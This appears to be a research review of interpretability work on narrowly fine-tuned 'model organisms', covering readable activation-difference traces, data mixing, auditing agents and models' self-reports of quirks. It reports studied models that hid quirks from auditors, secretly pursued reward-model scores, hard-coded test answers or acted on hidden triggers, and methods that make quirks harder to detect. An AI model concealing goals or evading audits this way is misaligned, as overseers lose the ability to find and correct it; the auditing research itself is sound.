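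The cat-loving model is harder for the overfitting hypothesis to explain. The loss tests used only false-fact organisms, whose training documents all discuss their subject openly, whereas the cat model was trained only on number sequences. The hypothesis can still apply if a push towards cats makes those numbers slightly easier to predict. This is plausible because a cat-loving copy of the same original model generated them. If that copy's preference affected which numbers it chose, a similar preference in the second copy might have the same effect. In that case, replacing the activation along the cat direction should raise the loss on the number sequences.

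## Do the traces survive broader or mixed training data?

If the push towards baking reaches unrelated text because the training data contains only cake documents, adding other subjects should weaken it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this by retraining Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on the usual 40,000 synthetic documents plus between 4,000 (a ratio of 1:0.1) and 80,000 (1:2) samples from C4, a public collection of web pages.

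The results are averages over three sets of false facts: the cake advice, the Kansas vote and the approval of Relyvrio. The caption of the main chart gives the number as five, but this is probably a mistake, because the text gives it as three and a footnote names them.

### A little web text goes a long way

Adding one web sample for every ten documents already made the trace much weaker. The drop was largest in Llama, where the trace fell to the baseline at this ratio. In Qwen and Gemma, it kept shrinking as the researchers added more web text. With two web samples per document, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline in all three models, though some relevant tokens remained in Qwen at every ratio.

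The number of false-fact documents about cakes stayed at 40,000 throughout, so a lack of them can't explain why the trace faded. The models also trained for longer, with three times as many steps at the 1:2 ratio, and longer training alone is unlikely to make a trace fade.

The auditing agents also did worse. At a 1:1 ratio, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5 in any setting, so none regularly got the details right. An agent averaging just below 2 could still have recognized the topic in most of its runs, since naming the rough topic is enough for a 2.

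### Does the model still believe the facts?

A weaker trace is no achievement if the model has also stopped believing what it was supposed to learn. The researchers measured belief with a False Fact Alignment score, the mean of three measures:

FFA = (M + O + C) / 3

M is measured with multiple-choice questions that have one true and one false option, and it rises with the share of questions on which the model picks the false one. For the cake facts, the options might be an oven at 350°F and one at 450°F. O is measured with open-ended questions, where a judge model classifies each answer as closer to the false belief or the true one. C is measured by giving the model two descriptions of the world, one in which the fact is true and one in which it is false, and having it reason about which is more likely.

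The score can miss a drop in how often a model states the false belief, because the researchers discard open-ended answers that the judge finds ambiguous. Suppose a model states the false belief in 80 of 100 answers and the true one in 20. After mixing, it states the false belief in 40 and the true one in 10, and the other 50 are too vague to classify. O is 80% both times, although the model now states the false belief half as often.

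Llama's alignment score fell along with its trace, so mixing appeared to succeed in Llama partly because training failed to plant the facts. Qwen and Gemma lost considerably less alignment, while their traces still shrank a great deal. This is the experiment's best evidence that mixing removes some of the trace without removing the belief.

The researchers didn't train mixed and unmixed models to have equal alignment scores. They did train Qwen on fewer documents without mixing, using the cake and Kansas facts, and found that both the trace and the alignment score fell. Comparing a mixed Qwen model with a small-dataset one at the same alignment score, on the same facts, would show whether mixing has any effect beyond that of weaker training.

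### Mixing at equal strength

Szablewski and colleagues came closer to such a comparison. They compared unmixed models with models trained on a 1:1 mixture, matched for how often they showed a quirk. In eight comparisons on OLMo2 1B, mixing made the quirk substantially harder for an activation oracle to identify in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. The mixed models tended to be somewhat harder to read with the logit lens, though many of the scores were below the noise floor. There was too little usable steering data to draw a conclusion.

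This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, which found a clear drop at a tenth of that ratio. Matching the models on quirk strength may explain much of the difference. If mixing weakens a quirk, researchers have to train the mixed model harder on the quirk to reach equal strength, and that could bring the trace back. If so, some of the drop in the earlier experiment came from weaker quirks.

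I would not put it more strongly than "some", because the experiments differ in other ways.

The oracle reads activations differently from Patchscope, and the cake models in this suite were hard to read with or without mixing. For every recipe except the document-based ones, the added text came from a chat dataset with many duplicates, so it was less varied than intended.

The emergent misalignment models are a better case for mixing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports retraining them on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, once with the advice alone and once with unrelated conversations from the UltraChat dataset added. Mixing reduced the trace but didn't remove it, and agents with ADL results still scored higher than black-box agents with 50 queries.

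The misalignment itself mostly survived mixing. The researchers measured the share of a model's coherent answers (coherence score above 50) that were clearly misaligned (alignment score below 30). This share depended far more on the kind of advice than on mixing, with financial advice giving the highest share and medical advice the lowest. Coherence hardly changed either. So, at least for this family, a quirk can stay nearly as strong while its trace weakens, and emergent misalignment doesn't require training only on bad advice.

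### What is left of the bias in mixed models?

The researchers also repeated their loss test on the 1:2 false-fact models. On the false-fact documents, replacing the activation along the mean difference raised the loss about half as much as it did in the unmixed models. Longer training had probably moved the mixed models further from the original, which should make any such replacement more disruptive. Mixing itself may therefore have reduced the effect by more than half.

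Half is still substantial, given that steering these models produced almost no recognizable text about their training documents. A direction can evidently keep helping a model predict those documents after steering with it has stopped producing such text.

In the mixed models, the replacement slightly raised the loss on web text, whereas it had lowered it in the unmixed Qwen and Llama models. The researchers attribute the increase to the mixed models having also learned from the web text, so that their mean difference partly reflects that text and removing that part raises the loss. This is plausible, but general disruption could produce the same small increase. The chart's baseline of random activation differences can't separate the two explanations because it comes from the unmixed models.

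Mixing in web text changes the training incentive to represent the subject everywhere. It also works better than concept ablation, which blocked the mean-difference directions during training but left that incentive in place.

### Ordinary chat training

If narrow data causes the trace, broad training shouldn't leave one. For Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, readouts of the activation difference between the pretrained and chat versions did not clearly differ from the baselines.

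Qwen was an apparent exception. At the second token, the grader marked seven of 20 tokens (35%) as relevant to chat training, which would be a good score for a narrow organism. All seven were Chinese, including phrases that mean "on this basis" and "under the condition". But no other position in Qwen had any relevant tokens, and it's hard to see why these phrases would be typical of a chatbot. In Llama 3.2 1B, the grader marked tokens including "import", "def" and a number sign as relevant in the chat model's plain activations, but the researchers dismissed these as false positives.

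The test has two limits. The developers of these models have not published their chat training data, so the researchers used a public chat dataset as a stand-in to measure similarity and gave the token grader only a generic description of chat training. The more fundamental limit is that token relevance works only when the training data has a specific subject. Chat training covers cooking, code and tax returns, so no list of 20 words would identify it. The models may well have a large constant difference that the method cannot recognize, such as a shift towards a helpful tone. The result does show that chat training leaves nothing like the culinary vocabulary of the cake model.

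### Food, medicine and satellite images

Companies and research groups often fine-tune a model for a particular field, which is narrower than chat training but broader than training on 40,000 documents about cakes. The researchers used three versions of Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a model that accepts images as well as text. Daixuan Cheng and colleagues had trained one version to answer questions about biomedical images, one about food, and one about satellite and aerial pictures.

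The trace was almost gone. The token lists contained very little about these fields, and steering moved the answers only slightly towards the training data. The training examples were much less alike than those in the narrow datasets. This fits the overfitting explanation, because a constant shift in the activations helps less when the examples have less in common.

Even with this faint trace, agents that received only the ADL results did clearly better than black-box agents with 50 queries, but they did worse when also given five queries. They often mentioned the right field after reading the ADL results, then lost track of it while questioning the models. They could send only text, so they described pictures in words and asked the models to describe them back, which both models did similarly. The researchers found by hand that a simpler prompt often worked. When told "Tell me about this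 image" with no image attached, the original model usually refuses, while the fine-tuned one often describes the sort of image it was trained on.

The grades are not comparable with those for the cake model, because here an agent could earn a 2 for recognizing that the model had learned to describe images, without naming the field. The test could also have missed a trace, because ADL's inputs were plain text and a model trained on pictures of food may represent food more strongly when given a picture.

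The researchers conclude that the traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning. Six models are not many, but the pattern is consistent across them.

### A narrow dataset that left no trace

However, narrow data doesn't always leave a trace. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. Each training set had 2,000 medical questions, 1,500 with the relevant patient feature and 500 without it.

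They ran the Patchscope part of ADL on these models and scored the result so that 1 means no relevant tokens. Every model trained without added chat data scored at least 0.989. On the same measure, document-trained cake models they tested from Szablewski and colleagues' suite scored about 0.75 to 0.78.

The overfitting hypothesis could explain the difference. Training on the cake documents rewarded the model for predicting every word, including many about baking, whereas the clinical training rewarded only the choice of answer. A constant push towards medical vocabulary does little to help a model choose between options A and B, so the clinical training would do little to reinforce one. The 500 questions without the patient feature also taught the model when not to apply the bias. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the clinical datasets were also far smaller than the cake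 dataset, which alone could account for the difference.

The traces seem to depend on whether a constant push towards the subject would make the scored tokens easier to predict. A dataset can be narrow in subject without having that property.

### Mixing has side effects

Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default. Their clinical models had no visible trace for the chat data to remove, and adding it made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. They measured naturalness by having a judge model read solutions to school mathematics problems and guess whether the original or the fine-tuned model had written them.

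The added chat data gave the judge plenty of stylistic clues. One chat dataset was full of formatted lists, and models trained with it wrote 11.1% of their reasoning as bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Another dataset was terse, and models trained with it wrote about half as many lines as the original and used the first person about half as much. Mixing can therefore replace a trace of the quirk with a trace of the added data. A more varied collection might avoid this, but it would have to resemble the original model's writing quite closely.

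Their preferred recipe has two parts. They train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Then they move the weights part of the way back to the original model. With a LoRA update BA, the merged matrix is

W + qBA

where q lies between 0 and 1. In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, and only at 0.6 and below did it become too weak. Moving back towards the original also restored medical accuracy and made the reasoning more natural.

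Merging probably does little to remove a readable trace. Scaling a small update by 0.8 should shorten the mean difference by roughly 20% without changing its direction much, and ADL uses only the direction. This can't be checked on the clinical models, because they had almost no trace before merging.

### Quirks from ordinary training

Szablewski and colleagues tried two other ways of making a quirk less conspicuous. One was to build it into a model's normal training. OLMo2 1B's training data is public, so they repeated the model's preference-training stage with some of the data changed to favor the quirk. This approximates how a model might accidentally pick up an odd preference from a flaw in an otherwise broad dataset.

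The other was distillation, in which a clean student model trains on conversations written by a teacher model that has the quirk. The student and teacher were different types of model so that the student couldn't pick up the quirk through subliminal learning. The table shows how often a model that interpreted the activation oracle's answers identified the quirk from unrelated prompts.

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified |
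|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all recipes | 41.1% |
| Direct training, built into the normal preference stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher given extra preference training | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a teacher with the built-in quirk | 4.8% |

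The researchers matched each student to its teacher in how often it showed the quirk, so weaker quirks don't explain the low scores. They suggest that the unnatural style of specially written training data makes the quirk easier to find, and that a student avoids this style by learning from the teacher's ordinary answers. Results for built-in quirks were less uniform with other tools. For example, the logit lens worked comparatively well on the built-in version of the preference for Italian food.

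### Are narrow organisms good stand-ins?

Before the study of activation differences appeared, Cloud and Slocum (2025) warned in *Narrow finetuning is different* that narrow fine-tuning may be a poor guide to how developers train leading models. One reason they gave was that a subject may become too salient, meaning that a model trained only on that subject may represent it far too strongly in other contexts. Slocum had noticed that models trained on false facts brought them up in only loosely related conversations, which made the models too easy as tests for auditors. When Cloud and Slocum trained new models on documents mixed with general data, the models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less salient. They observed this informally and published no figures for it.

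They also pointed out that narrow training leaves most of a model's behavior out of the loss, so odd behavior can appear without being corrected. They suspected that what a model learns this way is fragile. A reader who had worked on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, replied that a small experiment had confirmed this fragility. He guessed that his team had underestimated the number of training examples needed by a factor of two to ten.

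*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measures how salient the traces are, which had been a worry, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the quirk. Salient traces could mislead research. A tool that reads the mean difference will do very well on cake models, and someone could conclude that it would also find a fault acquired during broad training, which may leave no such difference.

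There are decent replies to this objection. Cloud and Slocum themselves note that companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them, and the cake organisms are quite realistic for an auditor of such a model. They also suggest that a model with a secret goal might represent it even when the goal is irrelevant. A trace on unrelated text would then be realistic, but this is speculation. Another reader objected that all training other than pretraining on web text is narrow and has the same faults. Chat training left no comparable trace, which counts against that claim, but none of these studies tested the long runs of reinforcement learning on code and mathematics that developers now use.

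More realistic organisms are also not necessarily harder to read. In 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' suite, Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens read the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Among their own clinical models, race-biased models that had kept more medical accuracy were easier to read, while gender-biased models that had kept more chat quality were harder to read. These are only correlations, but they make it risky to treat an auditing tool's low score as proof that the test was realistic.

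Sheshadri and colleagues cite the readable traces as a reason for using more than one training method in AuditBench, though they mixed general conversations into the training data mainly to keep the models' behavior normal on most inputs. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several training recipes, as well as both original models and distilled students, all matched for how often they show the quirk. They introduced even their built-in quirks at a single late stage of training. They expect quirks from earlier stages to be harder still to detect, but this has not been tested.

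## Do the traces explain why models can describe their own quirks?

Some fine-tuned models can describe habits that their training examples never state. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025). They trained models to choose the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, without labeling either option as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the result with a model that describes its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking". Betley's team also trained models to write insecure code and to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a chosen word without saying it first or revealing the game.

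A self-report is a model's own description of its quirk, given on request and without examples in the prompt. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, attribute self-reports to the kind of trace that ADL reads. In their explanation, fine-tuning adds a constant direction to the activations. Because this direction is active on any text, it is also active when someone asks the model about itself. The later layers then turn it into words, much as they turn the cake vector into "culinary" when Patchscope is used.

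If the traces explain why models can describe their own quirks, a model's self-report and an auditor's token list have the same source. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* doesn't establish whether they do, because its experiment on removing the traces measured only how well the models predict text.

### Is there a constant direction?

The evidence is good for models with risky or safe habits. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently between risky and safe options, using a LoRA of rank 64 in a single layer. It then recorded the vector that the LoRA added at each of the last 20 tokens of two texts, a training example about lotteries and a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. A LoRA of rank 64 can add vectors in up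 to 64 independent directions, but this one used essentially one direction for both texts.

This result didn't involve asking the model about itself, but it makes the next step in the explanation plausible. A push that is present in text about a naval battle is probably also present when the model is asked about its attitude to risk.

The researchers plotted absolute values, so a push and its exact opposite look the same on their chart. The sign matters for ADL because opposite pushes would cancel in the mean difference. For the safe model, at least, an average over tokens was readable. The logit lens gave "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reducing in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada and Russian. It also gave "clarinet", which is unexplained.

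In two other tasks, the model had to identify a code-named city from its distances to other cities, or a randomly named function from its inputs and outputs. The LoRA again added nearly the same direction everywhere, and the model could often answer questions about the city or the function. But the top tokens from the logit lens made no sense, so a direction can supply an answer without being readable as words, at least with that method.

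### Adding the direction to the original model

If one direction is enough for a self-report, adding it to the original model should produce the same report without fine-tuning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* tests this by freezing the original model, training a single vector, and adding it at the last token before the model's answer. The steered model identified itself as risky or safe about as well as the fine-tuned one did. The paper proposes that this works because the original model already has a general concept of risk, which it uses for many purposes. Strengthening this concept is a simple way to produce risky choices, and it also changes how the model describes itself.

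In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to the other two settings from Betley's paper. They trained a rank-1 LoRA in one layer, found the main direction of its effect over 20 token positions, and added that direction to the original model. They also trained a vector directly. The table shows the share of answers they classified as correct self-reports. "Ring" and "spring" are the target words of two Make Me Say models.

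| Change to the original model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank 32, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| LoRA of rank 1, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Main direction of the rank-1 LoRA | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A rank-1 LoRA in one layer can write only along a single direction, so finding one is no surprise. The third row shows that how strongly the LoRA pushes along that direction hardly needs to depend on the text. The comparison with the much larger LoRA in the first row matters more, because it suggests that a single constant push is enough to produce these self-reports.

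The directions were also specific to each quirk. In a model trained separately on risky choices and on insecure code, the cosines between the two sets of vectors were mostly near zero. Applying a vector from one setting to questions from the other gave correct answers only 10% to 22% of the time. So each vector carries its own content, as the chain requires, rather than making the model more observant about itself in general.

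None of these vectors is the mean difference on unrelated text. The trained vectors show what adding a constant vector to the activations could do, and the extracted one comes from 20 positions rather than an average over 10,000 web pages. For the risk models the gap is small, because the LoRA shifts activations along the same line on unrelated text. For the insecure-code and Make Me Say models, nobody has shown that the direction that produces the self-reports is also the one an auditor would read from the mean difference.

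### When the answer is only a leak

A model with a constant push towards cats may answer "cats" to any question that allows it, including a question about itself. The answer would be correct, but it would be another instance of the quirk rather than a self-description in any useful sense. The questions in these studies often don't let researchers distinguish this effect, called leakage, from self-report.

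In the setting with the perfect scores, Bozoukov and colleagues asked the risk models, among other things, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and required a one-word answer. A vector that makes the word "risk" more probable everywhere will produce the correct answer. A vector could also influence their answers on a scale from 0 (risk-averse) to 100 (risk-seeking), because the one for safety in Gemma 3 12B also promoted words for lowering and reducing.

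The questions about code are a somewhat better test. A model that writes insecure code has to answer "insecure" to one question, "yes" to another, and a low number to a third, which asks how secure its code is, so no single token fits all three. But a model that considers all code insecure, not just its own, would also pass.

A comparison question would separate the two. Let p(self) be the probability that the original model names the quirk in answer to a question about itself, and p(other) the probability when the same question is about somebody else. With p′ for the fine-tuned model, the part that is specific to self-report is

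R = (p′(self) − p(self)) − (p′(other) − p(other))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model names cats 10% of the time, both as its own favorite animal and as the favorite of an unknown neighbor. After fine-tuning, these rates rise to 70% and 65%. Then R = 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, and nearly the whole increase in the first rate is leakage.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) uses such controls to study a related ability. Researchers injected a concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed. They also asked whether another model had received an injection, whether the model felt that it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A model that had merely become more inclined to say yes would say yes to all of these. The model made these false claims less often than it correctly detected injections, although the result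 was less clear at some layers. Bozoukov and colleagues list no comparable questions for fine-tuned quirks.

The difference is clearer with a hidden behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained Qwen3-14B to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a secret token. They extracted a direction for this behavior by subtracting the model's average activation on ordinary prompts from its average on the training prompts. When they added the direction strongly at layer 28 and asked the model about unusual behavior, 99.8% of the answers were in French, so the direction was clearly active. Yet one of these answers denied the quirk while displaying it: "Non, je ne présente pas de caractéristiques inhabituelles" (no, I have no unusual characteristics).

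Weaker steering at layer 22 stopped the model from answering in French, but it produced a correct report in English on only 8% of 100 questions, with five attempts at each. A LoRA that Kutsyk and Zieliński trained to keep the same direction active during self-reports reached 89%. Its training also included ordinary English continuations of openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", which teach the model to talk about itself. Without those continuations, 498 of 500 answers were in French and none described the behavior. Replacing the direction with a random one of the same length also produced no correct reports. The direction supplied the content of the report, but its presence alone wasn't enough to make the model describe the behavior.

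### A trace without a report, and a report without a trace

Kutsyk and Zieliński also came close to testing the whole chain when they tried to explain why their method did poorly on one model. They had fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to answer "Name a place related to the number N" with formerly German cities, such as Danzig and Königsberg. The data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to bring up German nationalism and the imperial and Nazi eras in other conversations. Of two further models, one had learned to answer trivia questions with absurd falsehoods and the other to slip poisonous ingredients into fish recipes.

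For each fine-tuned model, they computed the mean difference between its activations and the original model's on ordinary instructions unrelated to the training. This is nearly ADL's mean difference, except that it uses the last token of chat prompts instead of the first five tokens of web pages. They read the difference with the logit lens at layer 32 of 40 and counted the words related to the training among the top 100 tokens. They then added the difference at half strength to the fine-tuned model's activations at every layer and asked the model about itself.

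| Model | Related words in the trace | Correct unaided reports | Change in reports after adding the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cities | 12 | 0 of 500 | +25 points |
| Poisoned fish recipes | 0 | 0 of 500 | −58 points |
| False trivia answers | 0 | 0 of 500 | −8 points |

The German-cities model had a clearly readable trace, with "Germany", "Deutschland" and "GmbH" among its top tokens. Yet none of the model's 500 answers to general questions about its behavior contained a correct report. A readable trace is therefore not enough for a self-report.

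The last column comes from a different test with only 12 prompts, in which the researchers began the model's answer with an admission of something unusual, such as "Yes. Sometimes I respond in". An increase of 25 percentage points means three more prompts with a correct report. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence that a trace from unrelated text can contribute to a self-report, but it is weak, and the steered answers look a lot like leakage. One was "the German Reich. The one with the Sachsenburg", which sounds more like the habit itself than a description of it. Before steering, the model had said that it "will start talking in German", which is on the right subject but leaves out the history.

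The fish model is harder to reconcile with the proposed explanation. Adding its trace cut the share of prompts with a correct report by 58 percentage points, so the model must have reported its harmful advice on at least seven of the 12 prompts beforehand. Yet its trace contained no readable sign of poison or recipes. The logit lens can miss things, and the opening words may have invited some kind of confession. But the researchers found ten related words when they applied the same lens to activation differences on the recipe prompts themselves, so it could detect the subject when it was present. The information behind the model's reports apparently did not come from a constant push towards poison.

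### Why a model may deny what its activations show

The models gave no reports of their quirks on general questions but many after a helpful opening, which suggests that the obstacle often lies in how they answer. Extensive training makes chat models describe themselves as helpful and harmless assistants. Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that one more direction in the activations can't be expected to override this.

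*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that when a model has to detect an injected concept, certain internal features promote the answer "No" by default and suppress reports of the concept. A trained bias vector may help by making the model more likely to answer "Yes". The experiments used injected concepts such as "bread" rather than fine-tuned quirks, but the same default could explain why a model with a readable trace denies having a quirk.

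Training a model to answer questions about its own fine-tuning helps, as we would expect if the difficulty lies in answering them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small LoRA updates, each giving a model a favorite topic that it mentioned only after a secret code. They then trained another LoRA, the adapter, on 4,660 of these updates so that a model carrying both would answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the remaining 100 topics, Qwen3-4B scored 1.21 out of 5 without the adapter and 4.76 with it.

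The secret code explains why these models didn't describe their quirks, since they behaved normally without it. That explanation mostly doesn't apply to a second experiment, in which Goel and colleagues trained models on 100 news stories about a single event, always in response to the same request for a story. This dataset was very narrow, yet when asked what headline they had been trained on, the models scored 1.00, the worst possible result. An adapter trained for this task raised the score to 4.22 in Qwen3-4B and 4.56 in Gemma 3 4B. Nobody measured whether these models had traces on unrelated text.

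Adding the code to the topic question gave an intermediate score. This is a clear case of leakage, though it looks like self-report. The model has learned to bring up basketball after the code, so it does the same when the question about its training follows the code.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar adapter on a much wider range of behaviors. Without it, models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters described their behavior less than 10% of the time, regardless of size. The adapter raised the rate to 37.7% in the smallest model and 77.3% in the largest. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

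The AuditBench models had learned not to disclose their quirks, so their failure to describe them is weaker evidence about whether models can describe ordinary quirks. Two of them, one that flattered Anthropic researchers and one that hard-coded test answers, never described their quirks when asked directly. With the adapter, they did so correctly 22% to 26% of the time. Another model, which secretly pursued high scores from its reward model, described two of its 52 known habits without the adapter and 16 with it, including one it had picked up without direct training. It never disclosed that it was pursuing high scores.

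It isn't clear whether the adapters read the same traces as ADL. Citing the work on readable traces, Shenoy and colleagues tried to prevent adapters from relying on them by mixing ordinary chat into some of their training sets and including examples in which the wrong trigger produced normal behavior. In one experiment, they trained an adapter on models that all shared an AuditBench behavior from the start. The adapter had only learned to describe what further fine-tuning added, so one would expect it to treat the shared behavior as normal, but it still described that behavior 8% to 10% of the time. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter works from the changed weights or from the activations.

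### Reports that a topic could not supply

The chain works best when the quirk is a single concept, such as risk, but some self-reports contain far more. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the randomly generated preferences of imaginary people. Each set of preferences consisted of five weights between −100 and 100, so one person might care a great deal about a washing machine's noise and slightly prefer a high price. The models never saw the weights, only a total of 5,000 choices between products that the imaginary people would make based on them.

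In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the fine-tuned models reported weights that correlated with those behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. A bias towards washing machines would be enough to identify the subject, but not how much the person cares about noise. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that the training may have stored the preferences as facts that the model can look up, in which case the model would be remembering its preferences rather than observing how it decides. That would also be a different mechanism from a constant topic bias.

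Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed this ability through training in Qwen3-32B, with 100 imaginary people. They measured the correlation between the intended weights and those implied by the model's choices, and the correlation between the implied weights and those the model reported. The numbers are steps in training:

| Training step | Choices follow the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
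|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to act on the preferences well before it could describe them. In between, their location in the LoRA changed. When the researchers removed the LoRA's layers one after another, the later version lost its abilities five or six layers earlier in the network. In the smaller Qwen3-14B, which couldn't report its preferences after normal training, restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports much more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the model's existing machinery to put it into words. By this account, a constant direction that appears too late in the network would not help the model describe its preferences.

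Conditional behavior causes a different problem. Surprisingly, a constant vector can produce it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, one fixed vector made Gemma choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger, with nearly perfect accuracy. The vector seems to work by changing what the last token attends to, so that this token picks up the trigger if there is one. But neither the vector nor the corresponding LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, and both did worse on that test than the original model. The failure isn't universal, since Betley's team had obtained better results with their own models.

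The adapters also report behaviors much better than the conditions that trigger them. When Goel and colleagues trained theirs to name the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right in any of five models. They suspect that naming a behavior only requires setting it off, while naming the trigger requires working backwards from the model's detection of it. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reported that some models had learned to comply with encrypted harmful requests, but did not mention the encryption. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that correct reports often included an invented condition, such as switching to French after a greeting in Spanish. These results fit a direction that represents what the model produces but not when. They support the chain to that extent, but also show that it can explain little of a conditional quirk.

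### Experiments that could decide

The most direct test is to take a model that describes its quirk unaided, remove the mean difference from its activations, and ask again. This could be done by applying the replacement that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used in its loss test while the model answers questions about itself. If the reports disappear, the direction is necessary for them. If the model still describes its quirk, the trace does not explain that model's reports, however readable it is.

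Removing the direction may also remove the quirk, and if a model no longer takes risks, it would be accurate for it to stop calling itself risk-seeking. The test is therefore informative only if the model's self-reports and its behavior change by different amounts. The test also needs a comparison direction along which fine-tuning moved the activations just as far. No published study appears to have run this test.

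The reverse test is to take the mean difference from unrelated text, add it to the original model and ask for a self-report. Existing experiments come closer to this test. Bozoukov and colleagues added vectors to the original model, but those vectors weren't mean differences from unrelated text. Kutsyk and Zieliński took theirs from unrelated text but added it to the fine-tuned model, which already had the quirk. In the early experiments with the cake model, researchers added the mean difference from unrelated text to the original model and got documents about baking, but they didn't report asking the model to describe itself. Running the full test would take little work. It would also need questions about other people's habits, since a model pushed towards baking will probably say that everyone loves cakes.

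Researchers could also separate the trace from the strength of the quirk by comparing models that show a quirk equally often but differ in how readable their traces are. If the chain holds, models with clearer traces should describe themselves better. Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices, but only one model in each pair reported its preferences accurately (a correlation above 0.9, compared with below 0.3 for the other). They measured how strongly each part of the final LoRA contributed to choices and to reports, and found that the two patterns were more alike in the accurate models, with an average cosine of 0.34 compared with 0.08. They didn't measure traces on unrelated text.

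The contribution to choices peaked at layer 49 of 64 in the inaccurate models and at layer 38 in the accurate ones, the same layer as for reports. ADL reads the middle layer, here layer 32, and would probably miss a change that acts mostly at layer 49. Clear traces and good self-reports could therefore occur together without one causing the other, because both may depend on fine-tuning changing the earlier layers.

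Kutsyk and Zieliński made a cruder comparison, using two LoRA configurations to train models to insert French phrases. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, the model trained with one configuration described the habit in response to all 100 questions, while the other did so for 10. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked that both models had acquired the habit but didn't match its strength or compare the models' traces. Szablewski and colleagues' model organisms would be a better starting point because their quirks are already matched and their traces measured. The remaining step is asking the models to describe their quirks.
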